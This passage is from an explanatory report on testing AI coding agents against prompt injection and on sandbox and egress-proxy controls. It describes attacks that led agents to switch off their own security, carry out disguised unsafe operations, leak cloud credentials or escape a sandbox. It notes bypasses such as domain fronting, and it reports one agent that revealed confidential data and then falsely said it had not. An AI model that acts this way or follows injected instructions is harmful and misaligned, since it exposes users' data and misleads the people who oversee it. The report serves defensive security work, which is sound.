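A bigger problem was that the assistant typically ran with all its user's permissions, its main session ran outside the sandbox by default, and it could change its own program and settings. In theory, malicious text in a file, a photo or a search result could lead it to switch off its own security features. On a computer that grants administrator rights without a password, an attacker could then change users' passwords and keep control of the machine.

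Eykholt and colleagues do not report carrying out this attack. They argue that a patch could not remove the weakness, because it follows from letting an agent act as its user. That fairly describes the default setup, but users can reduce the danger by putting the main session in a sandbox, though this removes some of the abilities people install OpenClaw for.

### Judging success from execution traces

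Manual testers can discover how weaknesses connect, but they seldom measure how often an attack works, and a company can't afford to bring them back after every update. Automated tests are much cheaper to repeat, but many score an agent by whether it refuses a harmful request. In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that this is misleading. They instead judge success from execution traces, which are the tool calls, program output and file changes from a run.

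The researchers took unsafe operations from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark with 25 scenarios and 30 operations in each. The operations came as code to run and as descriptions in words. The researchers first directly asked the agent to perform each operation. Another model then rewrote the request to make the operation look like part of routine software testing. If that did not work, the model revised the request based on whether the agent had refused or had tried and failed, with up to two rounds of four versions each. Each run used a new container, and a separate checker used the trace to determine whether the operation had happened.

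They tested 12 combinations of three agent frameworks with various models, and two commercial products.

| Agent | Form of request | Refused when asked directly | Carried out when asked directly | Carried out after disguise and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 framework combinations | Code | 33.8% | 44.4% | 73.6% |
| | Words | 52.3% | 28.0% | 52.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 | Code | 17.2% | 79.7% | 96.7% |
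| | Words | 13.7% | 80.4% | 100% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 28.3% | 69.8% | 92.5% |
| | Words | 33.7% | 61.4% | 86.9% |

Ge and colleagues describe 44.36% and 28.02% as refusal rates in their discussion, but in their results table these are the average rates at which direct requests succeeded. They also give the last average for requests in words as 53.93%, although the figures in the table average 52.93%.

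The commercial products carried out most of the operations even without a disguise, perhaps partly because some operations, such as tax calculations and looking up stored values, do little harm. The researchers acknowledge that agents may be less likely to refuse these. The percentages therefore do not measure the chance that an attacker could take over a developer's computer.

The traces also show whether an agent refused a request or was unable to carry it out, so testers don't mistake a low success rate for safety. Agents using one framework, OpenCodeInterpreter, carried out only 6–14% of direct code requests. They refused just 32–47%, and most of the remaining attempts failed for other reasons. After the requests were disguised and revised, the agents carried out 59–69%.

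A further experiment with one combination shows why refusals are a poor measure. Disguising the request reduced refusals from 38% to 8%, but the share of operations carried out barely changed, from 60.4% to 61.1%. That share rose to 93.7% only when the model could also revise failed requests. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts, but three older attack methods with the same number of attempts often reduced refusals without reliably increasing the number of operations carried out.

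The study has other limits. All the requests arrived as instructions from the user, so the study did not measure indirect injection. The operations came from a single benchmark, and the checker looked only for predefined evidence, so it could miss harm that this evidence did not cover. The containers differed from real installations in their tools, permissions and network access. Both commercial products used models released in 2025.

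### Combining manual and automated tests

Ge and colleagues ran their automated study in their own containers, so it could not have found the internal storage or leftover files that IBM's testers found in the products' real hosting. IBM's testers, however, did not report how often their attacks worked. Automated tests suit known attacks that a company wants to repeat after each change, while people are better at finding new attacks and following them through a particular system.

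The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, examines PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework for attacking models automatically, in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*. It calls PyRIT a "force multiplier" for testers but not a full replacement for testing the whole agent system. Other developers are also trying to automate the search for new weaknesses. *A Safety and Security Framework* (2025) describes how AI models and agents, with human oversight, searched for risks in a sandboxed version of NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant and found some new ones.

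Automated verdicts need checking too. In one exercise AISI published, two judge models disagreed with human annotators about whether agents had behaved safely in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. For most languages, the judges were more lenient than the humans. A judge may also fail to reach a verdict. Noumi and colleagues warn against recording these cases as failed attacks, because they occur most often with the most evasive and severe responses. Checking a trace for a specific file change avoids much of the trouble with judges, but only if the testers know in advance which change to look for.

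A test by Praetorian, a security company, combined automated and manual probing. The target was a desktop application in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 managed records on another company's platform. The testers had a second copy of Claude probe the agent hundreds of times over a couple of hours, which revealed the kinds of request it tended to accept. They then continued by hand. The model blocked every openly malicious program they tried, but they eventually misled it about what a program did and gained control of the sandbox, where they found the application's code and system prompts. The client has since fixed the weakness.

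### Controls that NVIDIA recommends

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, an in-house group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, recommends many of the same protections as IBM's team. Its *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published on 30 January 2026, covers coding agents and lists three controls as mandatory and six as recommended. The guidance predates the IBM paper, but every control in it addresses a weakness that Eykholt and colleagues described.

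| Control | Status | Related weakness in IBM's work |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known, trusted destinations | Mandatory | Both products' containers could connect to outside servers |
| Block changes to files outside the workspace, the folder for the current task | Mandatory | OpenClaw could change its own program |
| Block all changes to the agent's configuration files | Mandatory | OpenClaw could change its own security settings |
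| Block reading of files outside the workspace | Recommended | The GitHub assistant's container could reach copies of other repositories |
| Run the whole development environment in the sandbox, with every program it starts | Recommended | OpenClaw's main session ran outside the sandbox by default |
| Use a virtual machine, so that the sandbox has its own operating-system kernel | Recommended | The agent-building platform's container could reach sensitive resources on its host |
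| Ask the user each time an action would break the isolation rules | Recommended | One tag covered everything the GitHub assistant did |
| Give the agent only the secrets that its task requires | Recommended | The platform's container held certificates and internal addresses |
| Delete or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | The platform's stored files outlasted individual sessions |

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits. The harness can inspect a tool call before it runs, but it can't control what a program does once the call has started it. Limits in the operating system cover every process in the sandbox, including those started indirectly, as in the attack on the GitHub assistant.

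Configuration files need special protection because they can define commands that run automatically, often outside the sandbox. If an agent adds such a command to a shared repository, the command can affect everyone who copies the repository. NVIDIA therefore wants users to edit these files by hand and never approve a change that the agent proposes.

For other actions, NVIDIA suggests that a company first block access to its most sensitive files in a way that no user can override. The agent can then work freely inside its workspace and take a few other specifically allowed actions. It must ask the user for permission every time before doing anything else, since an attacker could later exploit a permission that the user once gave for a good reason.

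This still depends on user approval, which IBM's testers found unreliable. But here the user would judge one specific action, such as a connection to a named server, and requests should be rare enough to get some attention.

The teams put different weight on filtering. Eykholt and colleagues at IBM include it among their four main controls, while NVIDIA warns that attackers can write prompts that get past filters, so model-generated code needs a sandbox in any case. Both teams recommend sandboxing, and a company with a limited budget should build the sandbox first.

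NVIDIA and Praetorian differ more clearly on outbound traffic. NVIDIA makes egress controls mandatory, whereas Praetorian calls outbound firewalling "not a primary control", though one that can greatly hinder an attacker who is already inside. Praetorian's client could stop its agent from running unfamiliar programs, but a coding agent has to run new code to do its job, so restricting where that code can send data matters much more.

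## Counting successes over repeated attempts

Although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, a failed one proves very little, because a language model usually picks each token partly at random. An agent that reads the same malicious page twice may ignore it the first time and obey it the second. If an injection works in one attempt out of five, a tester who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail and could wrongly conclude that the agent is safe. With ten attempts, the chance of seeing only failures drops to about 11%.

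### Two success rates

Published tests give the attack success rate in two forms that are easy to confuse. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The per-scenario rate after k attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeded. A scenario is one task combined with one attacker's goal, such as leaking a private file through a bug report.

Suppose the invented company's testers try ten scenarios 20 times each, and 12 of the 200 attempts succeed, all in the same two scenarios. The per-attempt success rate is 6%, and the per-scenario rate after 20 attempts is 20%. The per-attempt rate describes an attacker who gets one chance, but the per-scenario rate is more relevant here because anyone can keep posting bug reports.

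For a single scenario, a short formula links the two. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1%, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of success and 100 attempts give 63.4%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same. Real attacks often break both assumptions. An attacker who learns from failures raises p, while a company that notices the attempts and blocks the account reduces it to zero. If the agent keeps memory between sessions, one attempt can also affect the next. Testers can make attempts more independent by starting each one with a fresh copy of the agent.

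### Twenty-four leaks in 25 runs

In a phishing exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into launching Claude Code with a malicious prompt. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt.

The observed rate is 96%, but 25 runs is a small sample. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The textbook method gives 88% to 104%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval behaves better with small samples and extreme rates. With n runs, an observed share p̂ and z = 1.96, it is:

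(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 24 successes in 25 attempts, this gives a range of about 80% to 99%, so even at the low end the attack would work four times out of five.

The interval covers only chance variation between runs of this prompt with the same model and settings. It doesn't cover other wordings, and the average malicious prompt would probably succeed less often, since the researcher's prompt had already worked once. It also can't be used to estimate how many employees would paste such a prompt, because the exercise phished only one. More runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't remove these limits.

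After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The company added a unique string to the thread so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Testers who repeat an attack many times should also be careful about where they store the prompt.

### No successes in 30 attempts

Now suppose an attack fails 30 times in a row. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate could still be close to 10%. To find the upper limit, set the chance of 30 straight failures to 5% and solve for p:

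(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p ≈ 9.5%

The 9.5% figure is a one-sided 95% upper bound. If the true success rate were 9.5%, testers who made 30 attempts would still see no successes one time in 20. An attacker who made 30 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

If none of n attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Automated tests can run that many, but a manual team with two weeks usually cannot. For severe outcomes, it makes more sense to test a control that does not depend on the model, for example by checking whether the proxy blocks the destination.

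### Why the formula overshoots

Claude Opus 4.7's results come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in attacking AI models. According to Anthropic's engineering account, the attack success rate was roughly 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100. At exactly 0.1%, the formula gives 9.5% after 100 attempts, well above the reported 5–6%.

Rounding could explain the whole gap. A rate reported as 0.1% may be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which gives between 4.9% and 13.9% after 100 attempts. Anthropic's system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, gives more precise figures for Opus 4.7. After 100 attempts, they are 6.0% with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before acting, and 4.8% without it. Per-attempt rates of about 0.06% and 0.05% would produce those numbers.

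Differences in vulnerability between scenarios could also explain it. If only one of the benchmark's 19 scenarios were vulnerable, an average success rate of 0.1% would mean a rate of 1.9% in that scenario. The chance of at least one success there in 100 attempts would be 85%, but the average over all 19 scenarios would be only 4.5%. With two equally vulnerable scenarios, the average would be 6.5%. The reported figures lie between these, so they don't show which explanation is right.

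Other results show that unevenness matters. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Gray Swan's earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark and gives success rates after one and 15 attempts, including rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Rate on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Reported rate |
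|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 4.8–6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The prediction is too high every time, and rounding can't explain a gap as large as the one for Opus 4.5. The formula overestimates because using an average rate treats every scenario as equally weak. Extra successes in a weak scenario add nothing once the first attack has worked, and strong scenarios may hold however many times the attacker tries.

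An extreme case comes from tests in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Attacks succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times, and every success was in the same one of 14 scenarios. Attacks in that scenario succeeded about 7.5% of the time, so a developer should start there. The overall average alone could be misread as a small risk in every scenario.

Per-scenario rates can also mislead, since a single lucky attempt can change them. In the same kind of test, safeguards cut the per-attempt rate for Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the per-scenario rate rose from 50% to 57% because one scenario went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. A test report should give both rates, and preferably the count for each scenario.

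A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison of four large developers found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3. A buyer who sees only one score needs to know how many attempts the attacker was allowed.

### Attackers who adapt

Repeating a fixed set of attacks more times does not improve the attacks themselves. They were written before the test, often against older models, and developers may since have trained their models to resist them. A real attacker, by contrast, changes an attack after seeing it fail.

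Anthropic's engineering account calls the 100 attempts against Opus 4.7 adaptive, but the Opus 4.8 system card describes something closer to a fixed set. Gray Swan drew on a pool of contestants' attacks and picked those that had worked on several models. The contestants had adapted their attacks to earlier models, so the 5–6% mostly measures resistance to known attacks. Anthropic has since retired this benchmark because its models scored too well for the results to be informative.

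The same model did much worse against a stronger attacker. Gray Swan's Shade is an automated tool that revises its attacks as it goes. At first it found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models, so the two companies trained a stronger version against older Claude models, using 40 coding scenarios. This version succeeded against Opus 4.7 with extended thinking in 2.34% of attempts, but within 200 attempts it had succeeded at least once in 60% of the scenarios. Safeguards outside the model reduced these figures to 0.43% and 25%.

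The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed, Shade had twice as many attempts, and it had trained on the test scenarios. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know their target's setup, and that each further attempt makes detection more likely. Testing with a fixed set therefore tends to underestimate the success rate, while testing with an attacker trained on the same scenarios may overestimate it.

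Independent evidence on jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to break its own safety rules, supports the same conclusion. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed tricks for disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over several rounds. The study did not test agents reading hostile content, but an attacker can revise an injection in the same way.

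Newer models are getting better at resisting even adaptive attacks. Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5, compared with 7.03% against Opus 4.8. It succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5, compared with 23 against Opus 4.8. But Shade had again trained on older models, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 5.

Professional testers also wrote attacks for 129 web-browsing scenarios. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5 in ten attempts per scenario. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, which they are not, the result would still be consistent with about 2.3% of similar scenarios being vulnerable.

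When a company runs its own test, it should allow as many attempts as the attacker could make. An outsider who can post unlimited bug reports may get hundreds, while a phisher who needs an employee's help may get only a few. The testers should also be free to rewrite an attack after each failure and should record how many versions they tried.

### How the environment and the scoring change the result

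Two careful teams can test the same agent and get different numbers. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes. Agents carried out 12 ordinary office tasks, such as sending welcome emails or writing a public help page, with no attacker involved, and the testers checked whether private data ended up in the wrong place.

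Each institute developed six scenarios, and both ran all 12 on systems they had built separately. They used the same three unnamed models, with ten runs per scenario. Another model played the user and judged each run against yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety. The table gives the share of runs that met every criterion.

| Model | Singapore's scenarios, run by Singapore | Singapore's scenarios, run by Korea | Korea's scenarios, run by Singapore | Korea's scenarios, run by Korea |
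|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Most of the pairs are close, but model B's results on Singapore's scenarios differ by 23 points. With 60 runs on each side, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. The difference was almost entirely in correctness, since model B met every safety criterion in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of Korea's. Singapore's and Korea's systems differed in their tools, in how the agent talked to the simulated user and in how long a run could last, and the study does not establish which of these differences mattered.

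The scoring rule had an even larger effect. In Singapore's runs of its own scenarios, model C met 86.9% of the individual safety criteria, but it met all of them in only 55% of runs, and all the safety and correctness criteria in 23.3%. Someone could make the same model look better or worse by choosing which figure to report. For data leaks, the share of runs with no safety failure (here 55%) is usually the most useful, because one leaked password is enough to do harm.

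Some failures can make an agent look safe. For example, an agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues marked the safety criteria in such cases "not applicable" and left them out of the safety score. For model C in Korea's runs of its own scenarios, this removed 67 of 350 criteria, and the model met 80.2% of the rest. Counting the 67 as met would raise the score to 84%, and counting them as unmet would lower it to 65%. Penetration testers should likewise list injections that never reached the model separately, instead of counting them as successful defences.

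Singapore also left out 17 of 180 runs of Korea's scenarios because the agent had not finished within the 60-step limit. Model C's success rate of 19.2% is ten successes in its 52 remaining runs, and would be 16.7% if all 60 of its runs were counted.

Testers also need a rule for scoring refusals. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by a network of government institutes in which an agent failed if it responded to an injection by refusing the user's harmless task. Under a rule that counts only the attacker's successes, that refusal would be a pass. Both rules are reasonable, but the first measures whether the agent is safe and still useful, while the second measures only whether the attack worked.

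The judge is another source of error. People checked a tenth of the runs in the Singapore–Korea test. In Singapore's sample, they agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria but only 91.7% of whole runs, since one disputed criterion can change the verdict on a run. In one dispute, an agent had read only the titles of some bug reports and never saw the secrets inside them. The judge credited this as a protective measure, but the human reviewer said the run had not tested how the agent handled secrets.

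An agent's own report of what it did is even less reliable. While handling a refund, one agent told the customer about confidential risk flags on their account, then reported that it had not revealed them. For this reason, Baek and colleagues had the judge read the agent's messages and tool calls. Where data may have left the system, a record of the network traffic is better evidence than anything the agent writes.

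## Sending outbound traffic through a proxy

An egress proxy can control only the traffic that passes through it, so a company that relies on one has to close every other way out of the sandbox as well as choose which destinations to permit.

### A permitted request and a refused one

Suppose the invented company's coding agent needs a software package from a public registry. It runs an installer in its sandbox, and the installer requests the package over HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic.

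The installer first contacts a forward proxy, which programs connect to deliberately, and sends it a short unencrypted CONNECT request. The request contains the registry's host name and a port number but nothing about the package. The proxy finds a rule that permits this host, looks up the host's network address, opens a connection to it and signals the installer to continue.

The installer then starts TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS. Because one server may host many sites, the first message normally includes the site's name in readable form, in a field called the Server Name Indication (SNI). TLS hides the rest of the exchange, including the path (which package), the method (GET to read, POST to send), any access key and the content. A proxy that only relays the connection can still log the host, the time and the number of bytes in each direction.

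A decrypting proxy intercepts the installer's connection to the registry and presents its own certificate in the registry's name. The installer accepts the certificate because the sandbox's operator has added the proxy's certificate authority (CA) to those that programs in the sandbox trust. The proxy reads the request, applies any rules about its path or content, and sends it to the real registry over a second encrypted connection. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), an independent guide, describes this as an optional feature of Codex.

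Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent try to send a source file to the attacker's server. The program sends the proxy a CONNECT request with that server's name. No rule permits that server, so the proxy refuses the request without opening a connection. The program has not yet sent the file, so nothing reaches the attacker. The proxy's log records the refused host name, but not what the program was about to send.

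Some programs can't use a forward proxy, but the network can still redirect their connections to a transparent proxy. The proxy then receives no CONNECT request, so it has to get the host name elsewhere. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains how the cloud company's firewall reads the name from the SNI before opening any connection to the destination.

A host name can appear in the CONNECT request, in the SNI and inside the encrypted request. The program making the request sets all three, and they need not match. In its May 2026 documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic warned that code in the sandbox could exploit such a mismatch, a technique called domain fronting, to reach hosts that are not on the allowlist.

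### Closing the other routes

Programs usually read a forward proxy's address from an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to each program, but a program can ignore it. Codex ignored the setting for some of its traffic until version 0.143, released on 8 July 2026. According to *Proxy Hardening in Codex CLI v0.143–v0.146* (2026), sign-in, plugin downloads and several other functions each had separate network code that selected a proxy independently.

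Software that ignored the proxy setting by mistake mostly caused failed connections on corporate networks that required a proxy. On a network that also allowed direct connections, the same traffic could have bypassed the proxy and its log. A program written by an attacker would ignore the setting on purpose.

Removing every other route stops processes from bypassing the proxy. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes how OpenShell, the company's sandbox for agents, does this. OpenShell puts the sandbox in a network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes their own network. The only link out leads to the proxy, so a process that ignores the proxy setting still can't connect to anything else.

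Other products get the same result differently. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can reach the internet only through a local socket (a channel between programs on the same machine) connected to a proxy outside the sandbox. Docker Sandboxes, described in Docker's *Isolation layers*, run each agent in a small virtual machine and send all its outbound TCP traffic (the kind that carries most web requests) through a proxy on the host. The agent has administrator rights inside the virtual machine but cannot change the proxy's rules, because the proxy runs outside the virtual machine.

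#### Name lookups and internal addresses

Before connecting to a site, a program usually looks up the site's network address through the Domain Name System (DNS). This lookup can leak data even if the proxy would refuse the connection that follows, because the name being looked up can contain data and may reach a server run by the domain's owner. A forward proxy can do the lookups itself, so the sandbox needs no DNS access. Docker instead gives each sandbox an internal resolver that applies the same network policy to lookups.

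The answer to a lookup can also be dangerous, because whoever controls a permitted domain can point its name to an address inside the company's network that the proxy may be able to reach but outsiders can't. OpenShell therefore checks the address after its rules have permitted the name. It refuses private addresses unless the user has declared that exact host or allowed the address range.

The most important internal address to block is usually the cloud metadata service, 169.254.169.254. A cloud machine can query this service for information about itself, and the response often includes temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. NVIDIA blocks the whole range containing that address, along with the loopback addresses a machine uses to connect to itself, and no setting can override this.

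#### Protocols other than HTTP

A proxy that can parse only web requests cannot apply detailed rules to other traffic. For example, developers often use SSH to log in to remote machines and send code to a code host. SSH has no web path or method, so a proxy can permit it only by destination and port. Traffic that uses UDP, an alternative to TCP, can bypass a TCP proxy entirely. This includes the newest version of HTTP, which runs over UDP.

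Docker turns off outbound UDP by default and blocks ICMP, the protocol ping uses. Modal's *Networking and security* describes similar restrictions for the company's cloud sandboxes. Once a user sets a domain allowlist, Modal matches domain names only on TLS connections to port 443, the standard HTTPS port. It blocks plain HTTP, other TCP traffic and UDP unless the user has separately allowed the destination's IP address.

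Most coding agents can work over HTTPS alone, since the large code hosts also accept code over HTTPS. Blocking all other outbound traffic disrupts the agents little and leaves the company with one kind of traffic to control.

### Choosing the rules

A company that has just deployed an agent often doesn't know which sites the agent needs. If the proxy blocks every site that isn't on an allowlist (default-deny), the agent will fail at ordinary tasks until someone adds the missing sites. Allowing and logging all traffic at first avoids those failures, but an attacker can steal data in the meantime.

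NVIDIA's OpenShell combines the two approaches. From the start, it blocks any destination that has no rule, but its rules about methods and paths begin in audit mode, where the proxy logs violations and still forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends checking the log and then switching to enforcement. In audit mode, an agent can still delete data on a permitted service, so a company would do better to collect the log in a test environment with invented data.

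Products can also ask the user about each new destination, but users may again approve requests without paying attention. In OpenShell, an approved destination stays open until someone destroys the sandbox. In Docker Sandboxes, it stays allowed until someone removes the rule, according to Docker's *Policy concepts*.

#### By domain, path, program or identity

Firewalls traditionally filter by IP address, but Vercel points out that a handful of addresses now serve thousands of domains. Domain rules are more precise and are easy to read, but they permit everything an allowed site offers.

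Rules based on method and path can let an agent read from a service without letting it write. They require a decrypting proxy, and someone has to update them when the service changes. They also work badly for GraphQL interfaces, where every operation goes to the same web address and the request body specifies whether to read or delete a record. OpenShell can solve this by applying rules to the operation in the body, but this requires more configuration.

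OpenShell also ties each rule to named programs. It gets the program's location from the operating system, records a fingerprint of the file when the program first connects, and refuses later connections if the file has changed. This can stop an unfamiliar program from making connections meant only for the package installer. It helps less when the permitted program is an interpreter such as Node.js, which will run whatever script the agent has written.

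Identity rules restrict whose account a request can use. In the Claude Cowork leak, the agent used an attacker's key, and the proxy allowed the request because it checked only the destination. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that decrypts traffic and passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session token issued to the virtual machine sending them. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses.

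Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because a Cowork request looks like any other customer's request once it reaches Anthropic's servers. A proxy inside the virtual machine is more exposed to tampering than one on the host, so it works best alongside an outer proxy. A company would also need a similar check for every other permitted service where an attacker can open an account.

#### Whether to decrypt

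Decryption lets the proxy apply rules by path and identity and compare the host names in a request. One drawback is the extra setup, since programs keep their own lists of trusted certificate authorities. OpenShell has to set six environment variables so that common tools will accept its certificates.

Some programs will still reject the proxy's certificate because they accept only one particular certificate for their service. Docker's *Network policies*, a guide to an early-2026 version of its sandboxes, describes a bypass for these programs. The proxy relays their traffic without reading it, so it can't add credentials or detect domain fronting. Services that require a certificate from the client need a similar exception in OpenShell.

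A decrypting proxy also handles private code and access keys in readable form, which makes it a valuable target. OpenShell creates a temporary CA for each sandbox, so a signing key stolen from one would not work against other sandboxes. Decryption is probably justified despite these drawbacks for any permitted host that accepts uploads from strangers, including most code hosts.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

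An agent can leak an access key it holds, but a proxy that can rewrite requests removes the need to give the agent one. In the process described in Docker's *Architecture*, the agent has only a placeholder, which it puts where the key would go. After the request leaves the agent's virtual machine, the network policy checks its destination. The proxy then retrieves the real key from the host, replaces the placeholder with it and sends the request on. The response goes back to the agent, and the key never enters the virtual machine.

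An attacker who steals the placeholder gains nothing. But an agent that obeys an injected instruction can still use the real key, because the proxy adds it to the agent's requests no matter who wrote the instruction. This is another confused deputy problem, and the best protection is a key with very few permissions.

Convenience leads users to grant broader access. Docker's *Manage credentials* shows how to supply a developer's existing GitHub login token, which may cover every repository the developer can reach. By default, Docker also makes a stored service key available to all sandboxes. The proxy adds a GitHub token to requests for six domains, including the one for gists, which are snippets that people can publish or share by link.

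Claude Code on the web runs in Anthropic's cloud, in a sandbox that holds only a limited credential for a git proxy. The proxy checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is sending code only to the configured branch. Anthropic then attaches the real token and passes the request to GitHub.

Replacing a placeholder doesn't work when a program has to sign something with the key. For SSH keys, Docker forwards a connection to the host's SSH agent, a program that holds the keys and signs on request. Any process in the sandbox can request signatures from it but cannot copy the key. Docker turns this forwarding on by default, so a company that does not need SSH should turn it off.

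Real keys can still get into the sandbox by other routes. If a user signs in from inside a sandbox running a third-party agent, the token may stay there. Keys also commonly get in through project folders. Docker can give the agent a private copy of a repository and make the original read-only, but the agent can still read the original, including any password file the developer didn't mean to share. Someone should search the sandbox for real keys before assuming there are none.

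### An allowlist for a coding agent

The invented company's coding agent needs access to a model service, a code host and a package registry. For each one, the company should list everything a client can do there, including with someone else's account, and then permit only what the agent's task requires.

| Destination | What a plain domain rule permits | Narrower rule | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
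| Model service | Requests to the model; on some services, file uploads to any customer's account | Permit only requests to the model, and have the proxy add the company's key and reject any other | The provider receives whatever the agent puts in its prompts |
| Code host | Reading public code; posting comments and snippets; changing any repository that the key covers | Permit reading one repository and sending code to one branch, with a key for that repository only | A proposed change to public code could contain private data |
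| Package registry | Downloading and publishing packages | Permit downloads only | A downloaded package may be malicious |

The company may not need the first entry. If the harness runs outside the sandbox and only the agent's commands run inside, the commands have no reason to contact the model service. In Docker and OpenShell, the agent runs inside the sandbox, so it needs a route to the model. OpenShell provides an internal address for this. NVIDIA advises against adding the provider's real address to the allowlist, because the agent could then use a stolen key there.

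For the code host, the agent's access key matters as much as the network rule. The company's agent serves both public and private repositories, so an outsider's bug report could lead it to copy private code into a public comment. Separate sandboxes, each with a key for one repository, would prevent this even if the model followed instructions in the report.

An agent without the company's publishing key could still publish to the registry, because an attacker could supply another key in the injected text. To make access to the registry read-only, the proxy has to refuse publishing requests. A download request can also carry data in its address, but only the registry receives it, so an attacker would need some way to see the registry's records.

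NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* contains a sample policy close to this one. It specifies read-only access to GitHub's API for three named programs and to the npm package registry for two. But only the GitHub entry turns on enforcement. The npm entry falls back to audit mode, the documented default, so the proxy would apparently log an attempt to publish a package and then let it through. Anyone who copies the sample would need to turn on enforcement in the npm entry to block such attempts.

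Ready-made lists tend to be much broader. Docker's *Local policy* describes three presets: Open, which permits everything; Balanced, which permits common development sites; and Locked Down, which blocks even the model service until the user allows it. As of version 0.35.0, Balanced included all of Azure Blob Storage, where any Microsoft cloud customer, including an attacker, can rent space. Docker warns that its default entry for Google's services covers many services besides AI and advises users to remove entries they don't need.

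NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs agents in OpenShell, starts with a shorter list that excludes GitHub until the user adds it. The University of Cambridge suggests that its developers start with Docker's Balanced preset and widen access deliberately. That is convenient for ordinary projects, but a company with sensitive code should start with Locked Down and add what its agent turns out to need.

Even then, some active rules may be unexpected. Docker packages each agent's settings in a kit, and says that a kit's network rules apply under every preset, including Locked Down. If a rule permits a host without specifying methods or paths, the agent can use all of them there, even if a narrower rule permits only some. An explicit denial can still block specific methods or paths, because denials take priority. Docker provides a command that reports whether the current policy would permit a given destination,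 but it doesn't test whether traffic can bypass the proxy.

### Four products compared

The table compares the local versions of four products. The Codex entries on rules, decryption and credentials come from *Codex CLI Network Proxy*.

| | Docker Sandboxes | NVIDIA OpenShell | Claude Code | OpenAI Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the sandbox covers | The whole agent, in a virtual machine | The whole agent | Shell commands and the processes they start | Shell commands |
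| Most detailed network rules | Host, method and path | Host, method, path and program; GraphQL operation | Domain, unless the user supplies another proxy | Domain; a limited mode also blocks methods that write or delete |
| Decryption | In the forward proxy but not the transparent one | On by default | Not in the built-in proxy as of May 2026 | Optional |
| Credentials | The proxy replaces placeholders | The proxy adds model keys and replaces placeholders | Users can hide listed files and variables from sandboxed commands | With decryption on, the proxy can add headers |

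Coverage is the biggest difference. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and, when turned on, covers only shell commands. File tools, the web fetcher and MCP servers run outside it, so the sandbox's list of permitted domains does not restrict the web fetcher. Users who want one boundary around everything can run the whole program in a container or virtual machine, as Anthropic recommends.

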